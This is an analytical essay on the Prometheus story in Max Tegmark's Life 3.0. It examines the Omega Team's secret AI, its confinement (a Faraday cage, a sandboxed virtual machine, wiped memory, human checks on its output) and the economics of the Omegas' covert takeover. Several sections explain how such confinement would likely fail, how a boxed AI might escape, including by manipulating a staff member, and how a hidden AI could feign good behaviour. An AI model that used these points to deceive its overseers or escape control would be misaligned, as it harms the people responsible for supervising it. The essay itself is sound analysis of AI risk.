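# The Omega Team and the confined AI Prometheus in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

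## The book, its opening story and the ideas it assumes

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* is a nonfiction book about what artificial intelligence might do to human life, both in the next few decades and over billions of years. Knopf published it in the United States in August 2017, and Allen Lane published it in Britain. Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked for some twenty-five years on cosmology and quantum information before turning to AI. He co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology. The book's title refers to the third of three stages of life. In Life 1.0, evolution sets both an organism's body and its behaviour. In Life 2.0, which includes people, evolution still sets the body, but the organism can learn new behaviour. Life 3.0 could redesign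 both its body (hardware) and its behaviour (software). No Life 3.0 existed in 2017, so Tegmark opens the book with a fictional example.

Tegmark's fictional AI, Prometheus, appears in the book's prelude, a short story titled "The Tale of the Omega Team". Three expository chapters follow, on the state of the debate, what intelligence is, and the near-term effects of AI. Tegmark returns to the story in chapter 4, "Intelligence Explosion?", where he asks readers to skim the prelude again before he criticises and alters it. The science magazine Nautilus published a lightly cut excerpt of the tale online on 25 September 2017, titled *The Last Invention of Man*. The book's epilogue has a matching title, "The Tale of the FLI Team", after Tegmark's own institute.

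### The two versions

In the opening version, the Omegas, a group of researchers inside a technology company, have built Prometheus and made it very good at programming other AI systems. One Friday morning they set it to work on improving itself, and it soon surpasses them. They keep it off the internet because they do not know what it would do if it got out. They use it to earn money, first from small paid online tasks done under invented names, then from animated series that it writes and renders. The profits pay for data centres and laboratories, where engineers who have never heard of Prometheus build the inventions it describes, and many apparently unrelated companies bring these to market. The same companies pay for community projects, which often hire people who have lost their jobs. The Omegas then start free news channels, win viewers' trust, and use it to promote a political programme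 that weakens both governments and the old business elite. Candidates picked by Prometheus win one election after another, and coups and uprisings remove the few rulers who resist. By the end, a charitable alliance of Omega companies does most of what governments used to do, and the Omegas run the world with almost nobody aware of it.

The escape version, which Tegmark tells in chapter 4 under the heading "Prometheus Takes Over the World", starts in the same server room but follows the machine. Prometheus works out that people less able than itself control it and that it could reach whatever goal they have given it sooner without them, so it escapes. Tegmark offers several ways it might do this, and the longest involves a simulation of a team member's dead wife. Once free, it copies itself onto hacked computers around the world, earns its first money from the same online tasks, and then sells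 the computer games that the Omegas had thought too dangerous to release. It hires people through shell companies, and most of the colleagues they meet on video calls are simulations. It fills the internet with its own writing and builds robot factories in places where nobody looks, so that by the time anyone might object, nobody can stop it.

Between these two versions, Tegmark puts some darker variations under the heading "Totalitarianism". In one, the company's chief executive turns out to be a tyrant and uses Prometheus to watch and punish everyone. In another, armed agents raid the building and take the technology for a government, possibly a foreign one. *Life 3.0* therefore covers two dangers that later writers list separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists both AI takeover, by a machine at odds with human aims,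 and human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence. Tegmark's opening version is a human takeover and the escape version is an AI takeover, but they share nearly all their methods, including the quick money, the front companies and the persuasion. Anyone who doubts that the Omegas could buy their way to power therefore has a reason to doubt that Prometheus could do it alone, and vice versa.

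### Good's argument, and what the Omegas do with it

A narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A superintelligence would be far better than people at practically every intellectual task.

The Omegas think they can get from a fairly narrow AI to a superintelligence quickly because, in Tegmark's phrase, they "had bought" the argument for an intelligence explosion. The British mathematician Irving John Good, a wartime codebreaker, published this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Impett mentions in *Prometheus Wired* that Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on the computer HAL 9000 in *2001*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing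 machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than people are. Since people had managed to design the machine, it could presumably design something better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument implies that machine intelligence would keep increasing, but not how quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the process could slow to a crawl. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the design effort going into it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance). Suppose the machine does its own design work, so that the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.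 If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, which would not be an explosion. Good's premises do not establish which case is right, but Tegmark decides the matter for his story by having Prometheus improve faster and faster through its first day.

The Omegas also reverse Good's argument. Good starts with a machine defined as better than people at everything, so it must also be better than them at designing machines. The Omegas bet that a machine good enough at designing AI will soon teach itself every other useful skill. At launch, Prometheus is far behind people in many areas, including social skills, and is slightly worse than the Omegas even at programming AI systems, though vastly faster. They may well be right that it will catch up, but that depends on how skills transfer and doesn't follow from Good's definition.

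Good begins his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that records AI forecasts, he thought one would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not undermine his reasoning. He wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after this machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some collections of quotations, including organism.earth's page on Good, omit this clause, which makes the sentence read as an unconditional promise. Tegmark includes it both in the prelude and at the head of chapter 4.

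The Omegas cannot tell whether the condition holds. They are unsure how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they rely on confinement rather than on its being docile. Confinement, or boxing, means running an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a few outputs that people check.

### Speed and concentration of power

In chapter 4, under the heading "Slow Takeoff and Multipolar Scenarios", Tegmark identifies two features that all his versions share. The first is a fast takeoff, in which the machine goes from below human level to far above it in days rather than decades. Other writers call this a hard takeoff. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, contrasts it with a soft takeoff, which is slower and more incremental and does not involve runaway cycles of self-improvement. The second feature is a unipolar outcome, in which a single entity controls the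 Earth. Bostrom calls such an arrangement a singleton.

Takeoff here refers to the growth of the machine's abilities, not of anyone's power. In the opening version, Prometheus needs days to become superhuman, while the Omegas need many years to finish taking over. Tegmark, crediting Bostrom and others, notes that the two features are still connected. A team whose AI leaps ahead in a week has no competitors for a while, because nobody has had time to copy the technology. If the same progress takes decades, rival companies catch up, prices fall, and one player has a much harder time dominating. The opening story depends on this head start at every stage, but Tegmark does not claim that such a head start is likely. He reports that well-known AI researchers disagree about both features and concludes that "we simply don't know yet".

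### Two forerunners from 2014

Tegmark had sketched the plot three years earlier in an article he published with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. Its headline began *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, referring to a film then in cinemas about a superhuman AI. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) cite Good's argument and then, in one sentence, imagine a technology that outsmarts financial markets, out-invents human researchers, out-manipulates human leaders and develops weapons "we cannot even understand".

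The prelude turns most of that sentence into scenes. Prometheus's inventions flood the patent offices, its chosen candidates win elections, and investment firms find that their trading algorithms have stopped working because someone always outsmarts them. The weapons appear only in chapter 4, where Tegmark imagines the chief executive killing his opponents with arms "that they didn't even understand", which is almost the article's wording. The book, though not the Nautilus excerpt, also mentions the film. Some of the Omegas recall that the AI in *Transcendence* made its first millions on the stock market, and the team decides that it can do better by selling its own products.

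Hawking and his co-authors also drew the distinction on which the two versions rest, writing in the article that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. The opening version is about who controls the AI, while in the escape version nobody does. But the article only lists things one can imagine, and the list is hard to argue with because it gives no steps that a sceptic could examine.

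Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published the same year, describes more of a mechanism. Its sixth chapter sets out "cognitive superpowers", abilities that would help an AI take control. One is economic productivity, and its purpose is "making money to spend on taking over the world", according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

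Bostrom then describes a takeover in four phases. Before the critical point, researchers build a "seed AI" that depends on them but becomes steadily more useful in improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI does most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. A reader's blog summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes Bostrom as saying that the system is "strongly superintelligent" by the end of this phase. In the covert preparation phase, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out the plan in the open.

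Prometheus goes through much the same phases in the escape version, except that it stays hidden for longer, until it has factories that nobody knows about. Tegmark acknowledges part of this influence, naming Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro as sources for the argument that a confined AI would probably try to get out. The opening version departs further from Bostrom, because people do the covert preparation and the machine advises them. Money also has a larger role, since earning power is one item on Bostrom's list but the Omegas can do nothing without it. Tegmark specifies which market they enter, what they sell and why they turned down the alternatives, so readers can check these choices against real markets.

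### What Tegmark says the story is for

Chapter 4 begins by dismissing the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, which Tegmark calls silly and regards as a distraction from real risks. He then breaks an AI takeover into three steps:

1. Build human-level AGI.
2. Use this AGI to create superintelligence.
3. Use or unleash the superintelligence to take over the world.

"Use or unleash" covers both versions of the story. The first two steps overlap for Prometheus, which is far from general when it starts to improve itself. Tegmark argues that none of the steps is easy to rule out. Nobody has shown that human-level AGI is impossible. An AGI could keep designing better AGI until it reached the limits set by physics, which seem to lie far above the human level. And people came to dominate other animals by outsmarting them, so something smarter could plausibly dominate people. He admits that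 these arguments are "frustratingly vague and unspecific". The story supplies the specifics, nearly all of them for the third step.

Tegmark does not offer the story as a forecast and writes that readers should take such plots "with a grain of salt", since they mainly show how little anyone knows about what will happen. He still thinks fast and dramatic scenarios are among the most valuable to explore, whether or not they are the most likely. Unless people can convince themselves that such scenarios are extremely unlikely, they need to understand them well enough to take precautions in time.

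This claim is modest and somewhat hard to refute. A story this detailed is almost certainly false as a prediction, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. But Tegmark is asking whether any route of this general kind is open. A reader who decides that the online tasks could never have paid so well has found a fault in one step, but still has to ask whether the Omegas could have raised the money some other way. Still, "not extremely unlikely" is a weak standard, and a vivid story can make it seem easier to meet than it is.

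Tegmark never reveals the Omegas' ultimate plan for the world. He ends the prelude by asking what it was, and in chapter 4 he writes of their goal, "I honestly don't know". He says the same about what Prometheus ultimately wants in the version where it escapes. The note at the end of the Nautilus excerpt leaves readers to consider whether anything remotely like the Omega story could occur and whether they would want it to, and in chapter 5 Tegmark lays out a range of possible futures for them to choose from. Leaving the goal open makes for a good discussion, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from the pleasant parts of the story. Under the Omegas, schools improve, poverty falls, wars subside, and most voters think life is getting better. But the Omegas arranged all of this while they were gathering power, and once they have it, nobody outside the team can make them continue.

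## Building Prometheus and keeping it confined

Before the Omegas can use Prometheus to buy or influence anything, they have to build it in secret and keep it from escaping. In the prelude, as Nautilus printed it, the rest of the company makes money from narrow AI products and regards the team as dreamers who will always be decades from their goal. The Omegas encourage this view and hand over an improved algorithm now and then. Their chief executive picked them for idealism as well as talent, and he has warned them that a powerful government would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. They go ahead for much the same reason that many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, which is that they think someone less idealistic will get there first if they don't. This leaves them little time to find out whether Prometheus is safe before they switch it on, so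 they rely heavily on confinement.

### The launch weekend

The Omegas start Prometheus at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, having told their families and friends that they are on a company retreat. Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming but much faster, doing thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to drink a can of Red Bull. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself as version 2.0, which is a little better but still below human level. Version 5.0, at 2 p.m., far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks, and progress seems to be speeding up. By nightfall they put version 10.0 to work earning money.

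New versions of Prometheus arrive roughly once an hour throughout the day, with one in the first hour, three in the next four hours and five more by nightfall. If progress is accelerating, each version must therefore add more than the one before. This fits the definition Tegmark gives in chapter 4, under "What Will Actually Happen?", where an explosion is any growth that keeps doubling at regular intervals.

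In the same passage he explains why Prometheus can improve so quickly on the first day. An AI can write better software in seconds, minutes or hours, but better hardware might take months or years. The Omegas have made up for mediocre software with a vast amount of hardware, so Prometheus can double in quality many times just by rewriting its own code. Bostrom calls this spare capacity a hardware overhang. Tegmark adds a "content overhang", the copy of much of the web stored in the server room. Prometheus 1.0 is not clever enough to use most of it, but later versions can start learning from it at once.

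The intelligence explosion also requires the machine to cost much less than human programmers. An AI that did human-level work for $1 million an hour would not improve itself, because people could do the job far more cheaply. The prelude opens with all these conditions already in place, but a real project might not meet them. In a footnote, Tegmark says he assumed the economy and technology of his own day for simplicity, even though most researchers guessed that human-level AGI was at least decades away.

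Prometheus is still fairly narrow on Sunday morning. It read all of Wikipedia and a few million books on Friday, but the Omegas had optimised it for designing AI systems and writing software for dull online tasks, and it is bad at making films. It learns by watching them, taking about a minute to get through a two-hour film, its reviews and any book it was based on. After a few hundred films, which would take a few hours at that speed, it can predict quite well what critics will say. On Sunday night the team watches its first animated feature, and some of them cry at the ending. The Omegas had bet that an AI good at designing AI would soon pick up other skills, and Tegmark chose to make them right within three days.

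### The rules of confinement

The Omegas need one set of restrictions for Prometheus and another for the programs it writes.

Prometheus stays in the server room, with no internet connection. Its stored data include Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter, much of Facebook and a selection from YouTube. Its only output is the messages and documents it can send to one computer that the Omegas control. In chapter 4, Tegmark adds that the whole building is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks wireless signals, and that a strict protocol forbids the team to tell Prometheus anything about themselves or their workplace. The Omegas also do some jobs themselves, such as buying advertisements and recruiting staff, because they don't trust Prometheus with them.

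The stored copy of the web makes this isolation practical, since Prometheus can learn about the world without connecting to it. But the copy also weakens the rule about personal information. It includes much of Facebook, and Prometheus may be able to identify the Omegas from traces they and their families have left online.

The programs are harder to deal with, because a program has to run somewhere outside the server room before it can earn anything. The Omegas cannot fully understand what a complicated program written by Prometheus would do, and on a connected computer it might start spreading copies of itself. They therefore run these programs only inside a virtual machine, which is software that simulates a computer. Their virtual machine, nicknamed Pandora's Box, simulates an extremely simple computer with no keyboard, monitor, loudspeakers or internet connection. To transcribe a recording,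 the program inside receives a single audio file and produces a single text document. The system then erases the box's entire memory and reinstalls the program from scratch, so nothing carries over to the next job. Each program can do only one kind of task, and customers' recordings go only to the transcription program, never to Prometheus itself.

Pandora's Box confines the software only if the Omegas made no serious mistakes in programming it. The story compares the box's rules to the laws of physics, so that the software can no more get out than a person can travel faster than light, however clever it is. This comparison is too generous to the Omegas, because the laws of physics were not programmed by people who could make mistakes. Wiping the memory helps guard against such mistakes, since the software cannot build on what it learned before and has to find and exploit a mistake within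 a single job.

### What the Omegas could sell

The Omegas first choose work on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online market where customers pay people small sums for small digital tasks, such as transcribing audio, classifying images or describing web pages. This work suits the box almost perfectly because the inputs and outputs are simple, and a customer who gets good work can't tell that a machine did it. Prometheus 10.0 can do acceptable work in about half of the task categories. The Omegas rent computers in Amazon's cloud and run all of Prometheus's task programs there inside a virtual box.

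For its next business, the Omega Team wants a product that is highly valuable, purely digital and easy for people to understand. Digital products avoid manufacturing delays, and products that people understand, such as text and films, are supposed to be safe to release. The table lists the main options, including two that become relevant only later in the story.

| Option | What spoke for it | What spoke against it | Decision |
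|---|---|---|---|
| Small online tasks (MTurk) | Simple input and output, so every program fits in a box | Limited supply of tasks; too much activity would attract attention | Accepted as the first source of money |
| Shares | Better returns than other investors could get | New rules on derivatives after a recent crash; their own products should earn far more | Rejected |
| Computer games | Quick to make and very lucrative | Games need full access to the player's computer, so they cannot run in a box | Rejected for now |
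| Other software | A market worth hundreds of billions of dollars | The same breakout risk as games | Rejected for now |
| Animated films and series | Valuable, digital and easy to understand | Prometheus has to learn the craft first; rendering needs a lot of computing | Accepted as the main business |
| Inventions | A lead in every area of technology | Slow to manufacture; people have to understand and build them | Accepted later, through research reports to hired engineers |
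| Robots | Cheap labour for most industries; faster construction | Clever robots, or factories that Prometheus could control directly, might let it break out | Simple robots accepted later; the rest refused |

Games are the option the team most regrets giving up. They had seemed the obvious choice until the team's cybersecurity specialist talked the others out of them. Besides the problem of access to the player's hardware, the team worries that if it hid Pandora's Box inside a game, a customer who was good with computers might analyse the code, find the box and open it out of curiosity.

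The Omegas make some decisions for reasons other than fear of a breakout. They reject shares as a way to make money mainly because they expect to earn more elsewhere. They also consider having Prometheus hack companies for inside information, but drop the idea because it might draw attention. Oddly, nobody raises the more basic objection that Prometheus could hardly hack a company without an internet connection. The Omegas would have to connect it or release some of its code, which their rules exist to prevent. They also make their first films animated to avoid attention, because realistic simulated actors would lead people to ask who the actors were.

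The story does not explain why the Omegas prefer films to books or articles, which they had also considered. Text passes the test at least as well and is easier to inspect. Presumably films would make more money, and if so, the Omegas have accepted some extra risk in return for income. They also use the word "understandable" loosely. Anyone can follow a film's plot, but that tells them little about what else such a large computer file might contain.

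### What confinement costs

The Omegas would be much safer if Prometheus never sent anything out of its room, but they would gain no money or power from it. Everything they sell began as an output from Prometheus, and someone ought to check each output before the Omegas release it. Tegmark makes the general point in chapter 5, under "Enslaved God", his name for a future in which people keep a superintelligence locked up and live off its inventions. The more they worry about a breakout, the less of its technology they can use. To play it safe, they have to limit themselves to technology they can understand and build on their own, which is less advanced than what a free superintelligence would create.

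The Omegas refuse to build robotic construction plants that Prometheus could run. Instead, they hire large numbers of scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending the reports come from colleagues at the other sites. The engineers test the ideas, learn them and build the machines. Prometheus can predict how long people will need for each step, so it starts with tools that they can understand quickly and use to make better tools. This is much faster than ordinary research because the engineers avoid most of the usual trial and error. Even so, it takes up to two years to produce computer hardware much better than any before it, whereas Prometheus redesigned its own software nine times on the first day.

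In chapter 4, Tegmark calls this a "glacial pace" by Prometheus's standards and blames it on the Omegas' insistence on staying in control. The delay frustrates Prometheus. It also means the Omegas could fail by being too careful as well as too careless, because each extra year gives governments and competitors more time to discover the project or catch up with it.

The delay gives the Omegas less safety than they might expect. Their engineers check whether an invention works, but they believe human colleagues designed it, so they have no reason to look for a second purpose that a machine might have hidden in it. The Omegas could not ask them to look without telling them about Prometheus.

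Advice is even harder to check. Within its first week, Prometheus gives the Omegas a detailed, step-by-step plan for growing their business empire, which it keeps revising as it gets more data and computing power. They come to treat Prometheus as a "perfect oracle". They need it to write the plan because they cannot judge for themselves where a plan of that quality would lead after several years, so the plan can be risky even though it is only text.

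### Why the checks would probably fail

In chapter 4, Tegmark writes that it is "highly likely" that Prometheus would escape, because even he and his readers can spot several glaring security flaws in its confinement. Two of his reasons concern the people doing the checking.

Prometheus produces more documents and films than the Omegas and their employees have time to screen carefully. In the prelude, the film site opens with three series, each with three 45-minute episodes, for a total of less than seven hours of video. Within a month it has dozens of series in all the major languages, with new episodes every day, and Prometheus redraws the characters' mouths and gestures to suit each language. If twenty-four series each gained one episode a day in ten languages, there would be 180 hours of new video daily, and twenty-three people would have to watch for eight hours each to see it all once.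 Even then, they would not know whether the files were safe. Automatic screening would catch only the kinds of trick that people already know about. Hiring more checkers would not help much unless they knew what to look for, and every person who knows is another who might talk. The need for secrecy therefore limits the number of useful checkers, even though the business depends on producing more and more material.

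The other reason is that people relax. The Omegas are extremely careful on the first day, but their fear wears off as Prometheus keeps behaving well and never asks for information it should not have. Tegmark suggests that a few weeks might be enough. This good record proves very little, because a Prometheus that was content to stay would look the same from outside as one that was waiting for a better moment to escape. A single lapse would be enough to let it out.

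Tegmark's view that escape is "highly likely" is an opinion about defences he invented, and it assumes that Prometheus would try to leave. Still, it fits poorly with the opening version, in which these same defences hold for years while the flow of films, reports and plans keeps growing. The Omegas' plan works only if Prometheus never tries to escape or they are very lucky. They could improve their chances by releasing only as much as they can properly inspect, but they would then earn more slowly and give their rivals time to catch up.

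## Earning the first millions and billions

The Omegas first make money from small online tasks, then from a film and television site, and finally from owning companies that sell new technology. Tegmark gives rates of return, prices and daily takings for the first two stages, so readers can check his arithmetic. It is nearly always correct, but some of the markets he applies it to are too small.

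### The first weekend on MTurk

For every dollar the Omegas spend on Amazon's cloud computers, Prometheus's programs earn more than two dollars on MTurk, and customers typically pay after about eight hours. The team reinvests everything in computing, so its money doubles every eight hours. In the text that Nautilus printed, Tegmark describes this as a return of 9 per cent an hour, or eight times as much money each day. Both figures match the eight-hour doubling, since 9 per cent an hour multiplies a sum by 1.99 in eight hours and by 7.9 in a day.

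Growth stops at about $1 million a day, because earning more would attract attention. Tegmark does not give the starting sum, but it can be estimated from his other numbers. A profit of $1 million a day is about $333,000 in each eight-hour round. The Omegas get back two dollars for every dollar they spend, so they must spend $333,000 a round to make that profit. Suppose they begin at eight on Friday evening. If they reach the ceiling a day later, after three doublings, they started with about $42,000. If they reach it on Sunday evening, after six doublings, they started with about $5,000. The larger sum fits better, because on Sunday they already have a full day's profit of $1 million to spend on rendering their first film. A few well-paid researchers could put up either sum themselves. The speed of growth depends on prompt payment. If customers took three days to pay, the same three doublings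 would take nine days.

The ceiling of $1 million a day in profit is harder to believe. *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace* (Ipeirotis, 2010) counted about $529,000 worth of tasks between January 2009 and April 2010, or roughly $1,100 a day, a figure Ipeirotis thought was accurate only to within a factor of ten. The market grew after that. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) estimated that it had more than 100,000 workers, with at least 2,000 active at any moment. If 2,000 people work around the clock at $5 an hour, which is more than most MTurk workers made, they earn a total of $240,000 a day. The Omegas need about $2 million a day from customers to cover $1 million in computing bills and make $1 million in profit. That is about eight times this rough estimate of the whole market, and Prometheus can do only half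 the task categories acceptably.

Their accounts would also expose them. The Omegas have set up "thousands" of accounts under fictitious names. With 5,000 accounts, each would have to earn $400 a day, the pay for eighty hours of human work at $5 an hour. To keep each invented person to a believable eight-hour day, they would need 50,000 accounts, about half the number of real workers. Amazon would be in a good position to notice because it both pays the workers and rents out the computers.

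A more realistic profit might be $50,000 a day, which would slow the Omegas down but not stop them. If their first film ran for ninety minutes and cost nearly $1 million to render, a 45-minute episode would cost about half a million, and the nine episodes they have ready for their launch would cost $4.5 million. At $50,000 a day they would need three months to save that much, or less if Prometheus quickly found cheaper ways to render. They could also ask their company for the money, since $4.5 million is not much for a large technology company. But they use MTurk mainly to avoid what Tegmark calls "awkward cash requests to the chief financial officer", so a smaller market would mean either a delay or one more person wondering what the money is for.

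Tegmark's other assumption about MTurk, that customers cannot tell good work by an AI from good work by a person, has held up well. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts, then checked the summaries and the workers' keystrokes for signs of machine writing. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and covered a single task, but it suggests that workers were selling AI output as their own, as the Omegas did, within months of ChatGPT's release. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) describes a program that answers online surveys by itself, built by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. It passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks, the questions meant to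 catch careless or automated respondents. It cost about five cents per survey, for which a person might be paid $1.50. That is a return of thirty dollars for every dollar spent, compared with two for the Omegas. But anyone can now buy this ability, so nobody has the market to themselves as the Omegas did.

### The games they never sold

The Omegas expected to make a computer game in 24 hours with $1 million of computing and earn $250 million from it in its first week, but their security specialist talked them out of the plan. It would have doubled their money eight times in eight days, a return of 3 per cent an hour. This is far slower than MTurk, where their money doubled three times a day, though Tegmark has them call it only slightly worse. But games would keep earning long after MTurk had run out of tasks.

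The team's benchmark is *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, which Tegmark says took over $400 million in its first week in 2011. A superhuman designer could easily be imagined matching that once, but the team plans to release more games every day until they have earned $10 billion, supposedly without coming close to saturating the market. At $250 million each, this takes forty games. If the Omegas released one a day, they would soon be earning about $91 billion a year, while the research firm Newzoo put worldwide spending on games in 2017 at about $109 billion. Players would have to nearly double their spending or stop buying almost all other games. The Omegas therefore probably gave up less money for safety's sake than they thought.

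### Ten million dollars a day, then a hundred

The film and television site opens on the Friday after the launch weekend. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents, with discounts for a whole series. The site brings in $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months, and brings in more than $100 million a day after three.

These figures are surprisingly consistent. If daily revenue grew by a constant percentage from $10 million to $100 million over two months, it would reach about $32 million halfway through, which matches Netflix's daily average for 2017, when its revenue was about $11.7 billion. At that growth rate, the site would take in about $2.3 billion over its second and third months, and the Omegas would have their first billion within about ten weeks of opening. If revenue stayed at $100 million a day after the third month, they would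 reach the $10 billion they had hoped to make from games five or six months after opening.

To bring in $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode, the Omegas would have to sell about 204 million episodes daily, and more after discounts. At 45 minutes an episode, viewers would watch 153 million hours a day, not counting the free episodes. Netflix reported in 2017 that its members watched about 140 million hours a day. By the end of that year, ten years after it began streaming, it had nearly 118 million members and thousands of titles. The Omegas would need at least as much viewing after three months, with a catalogue that had dozens of series at the end of its first month.

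Tegmark says the site is cheaper than its competitors, which is true for someone who watches only a little. But the average Netflix member watched more than an hour a day, or about 1.6 episodes of the Omegas' length. That would cost 78 cents a day on the Omegas' site, or about $23 a month, when Netflix's standard American plan cost $10 or $11. The deal gets worse the more someone watches. An addictive product can still sell at that price, but the Omegas would be relying on quality, with little help from low prices. They would also have to sell credit in larger amounts, because a card payment often carries a fixed fee of around 30 cents, which would take most of a 49-cent sale.

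Tegmark's explanation of the advertising doesn't quite work either. He says that the Omegas can afford to advertise aggressively because their production costs are close to zero. But rendering is expensive at first, and until the site has customers, the Omegas' only income is from MTurk. The early growth therefore depends heavily on press coverage and on viewers telling their friends. Prometheus might be good enough at storytelling to generate that attention, and popular things sometimes spread very quickly. But an unknown site would need around 13 million people buying episodes every day by the end of its first month.

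Even if all of this goes to plan, the Omegas' money is now growing much more slowly than it did on MTurk. A tenfold rise in two months means doubling about every 18 days, which is some fifty times slower, even though Prometheus has become far more capable. Growth is now limited by how quickly people hear about the site, try an episode and find time for the next one, which doesn't depend on who made the film.

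### Inventions at the speed of engineers

The slowdown continues when the Omegas move into physical products. Their engineers, working from Prometheus's disguised reports, need up to two years to build the better computer hardware. Other companies that the team secretly controls sell inventions to the public. A South Korean firm sells a battery that stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery, has half the mass, and charges in under a minute. A Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel that is twice as efficient as the best competitor, and a German firm sells a wire that superconducts at room temperature.

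Prometheus can shorten only part of the work behind such products. Suppose an ordinary research project takes ten years, seven of which go on ideas that turn out not to work. If Prometheus knows the right answer, the engineers save those seven years. They still need the other three to understand the design, order parts, build a factory and test what it produces. Even if Prometheus thought a thousand times faster, those three years would remain. Hiring more engineers helps with jobs that people can do in parallel, but many steps must happen in sequence because each new tool is needed to make the next.

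The engineers ease this limit by following the quickest route Prometheus can plan and by using their own machines to build better ones, which saves money and makes them less dependent on outside suppliers. Later steps may therefore go faster than earlier ones, and the Omegas would still be far ahead of rivals who have to go through the failures. Medicine is harder to speed up. The story's cancer and weight-loss drugs are both in Phase II trials, which test whether a treatment works in a fairly small group of patients. However well a drug is designed, doctors have to give it to people and wait to see the effects.

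| Source of income | Figures in the story | Time to double | What limits growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | About $1 million a day | 8 hours | Supply of tasks and fear of discovery |
| Games (planned, never sold) | $1 million becomes $250 million | 1 day | Players' money and time |
| Films and series | $10 million a day, then over $100 million two months later | About 18 days | Finding viewers |
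| Inventions | Much better hardware within two years; no sums given | Not given | People's speed at learning, building and testing |

The Omegas use the new hardware only to upgrade Prometheus, and they can keep it secret because the machines never leave their buildings. Competitors can buy and take apart inventions such as batteries, so the team protects those with patents. It files so many through intermediaries that Tegmark describes the world's patent offices as flooded.

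Patents bring problems that Tegmark does not mention. An application has to explain how the invention works, and patent offices normally publish it after 18 months, so competitors could read Prometheus's ideas even if they could not legally use them. An application also has to name an inventor, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a US appeals court confirmed that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law. The Omegas' intermediaries would therefore have to name people who had not thought of the inventions, and a court can strike down a patent that names the wrong inventor. A company facing ruin from a new battery would have a strong reason to sue, and its lawyers could ask the supposed inventors under oath how they came up with it.

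### Hiding who owns it all

The film site's cover story is that it buys most of its material from independent producers, typically high-tech startups in poorer regions. The Omegas place these fake suppliers in cities such as Tiruchchirappalli in southern India and Yakutsk in Siberia, which few journalists are likely to visit. The suppliers employ only marketing and administrative staff, who tell visitors that the production team works elsewhere and isn't giving interviews. Once the site's success leads people to suspect that a powerful AI is behind it, the Omegas open an office in Manhattan, hire spokespeople and pay real screenwriters around the world to develop new series. There are so many subcontractors that most employees assume somebody else is doing most of the work.

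The Omegas hide their computing in the same way. Large cloud bills might raise questions, so they build their own data centres through shell companies. The centres run largely on solar power and use ordinary parts. Their staff think they are running a commercial cloud service whose sales team works remotely. Lawyers add further layers of companies between the Omegas and the technology firms.

This arrangement is good at stopping any single employee from working out the truth, but it would do much less against someone who collected information from several places. Animation is a fairly small profession, and a site that adds new episodes every day in all the major languages ought to employ thousands of people. Sooner or later a journalist or a rival studio would look for them, without needing to travel to Yakutsk, and fail to find a single animator who had worked on any of the programmes. A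 bank or tax inspector could also notice that the suppliers receive large payments but pay hardly any wages. The data centres have a similar weakness, because they use a great deal of electricity and have no customers.

People who discovered in 2017 that the studios were fake might have suspected money laundering before they suspected an AI like Prometheus. That would have quickly brought in the police, who could have found the Omegas by accident while looking for criminals. A team trying the same thing today could tell an easier lie. It could say that it makes cartoons with commercial AI tools and a small staff, and many people would believe it. The Omegas need their invented suppliers only because no publicly known AI in their world could do the work.

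### What AI can now earn

The best evidence on whether real AI could do work like this comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on 240 paid freelance projects, mostly from experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects range from product design and architecture to video, audio and data analysis. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on each and charged an average of $632.60, though half of the projects cost $200 or less. An AI receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the finished job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

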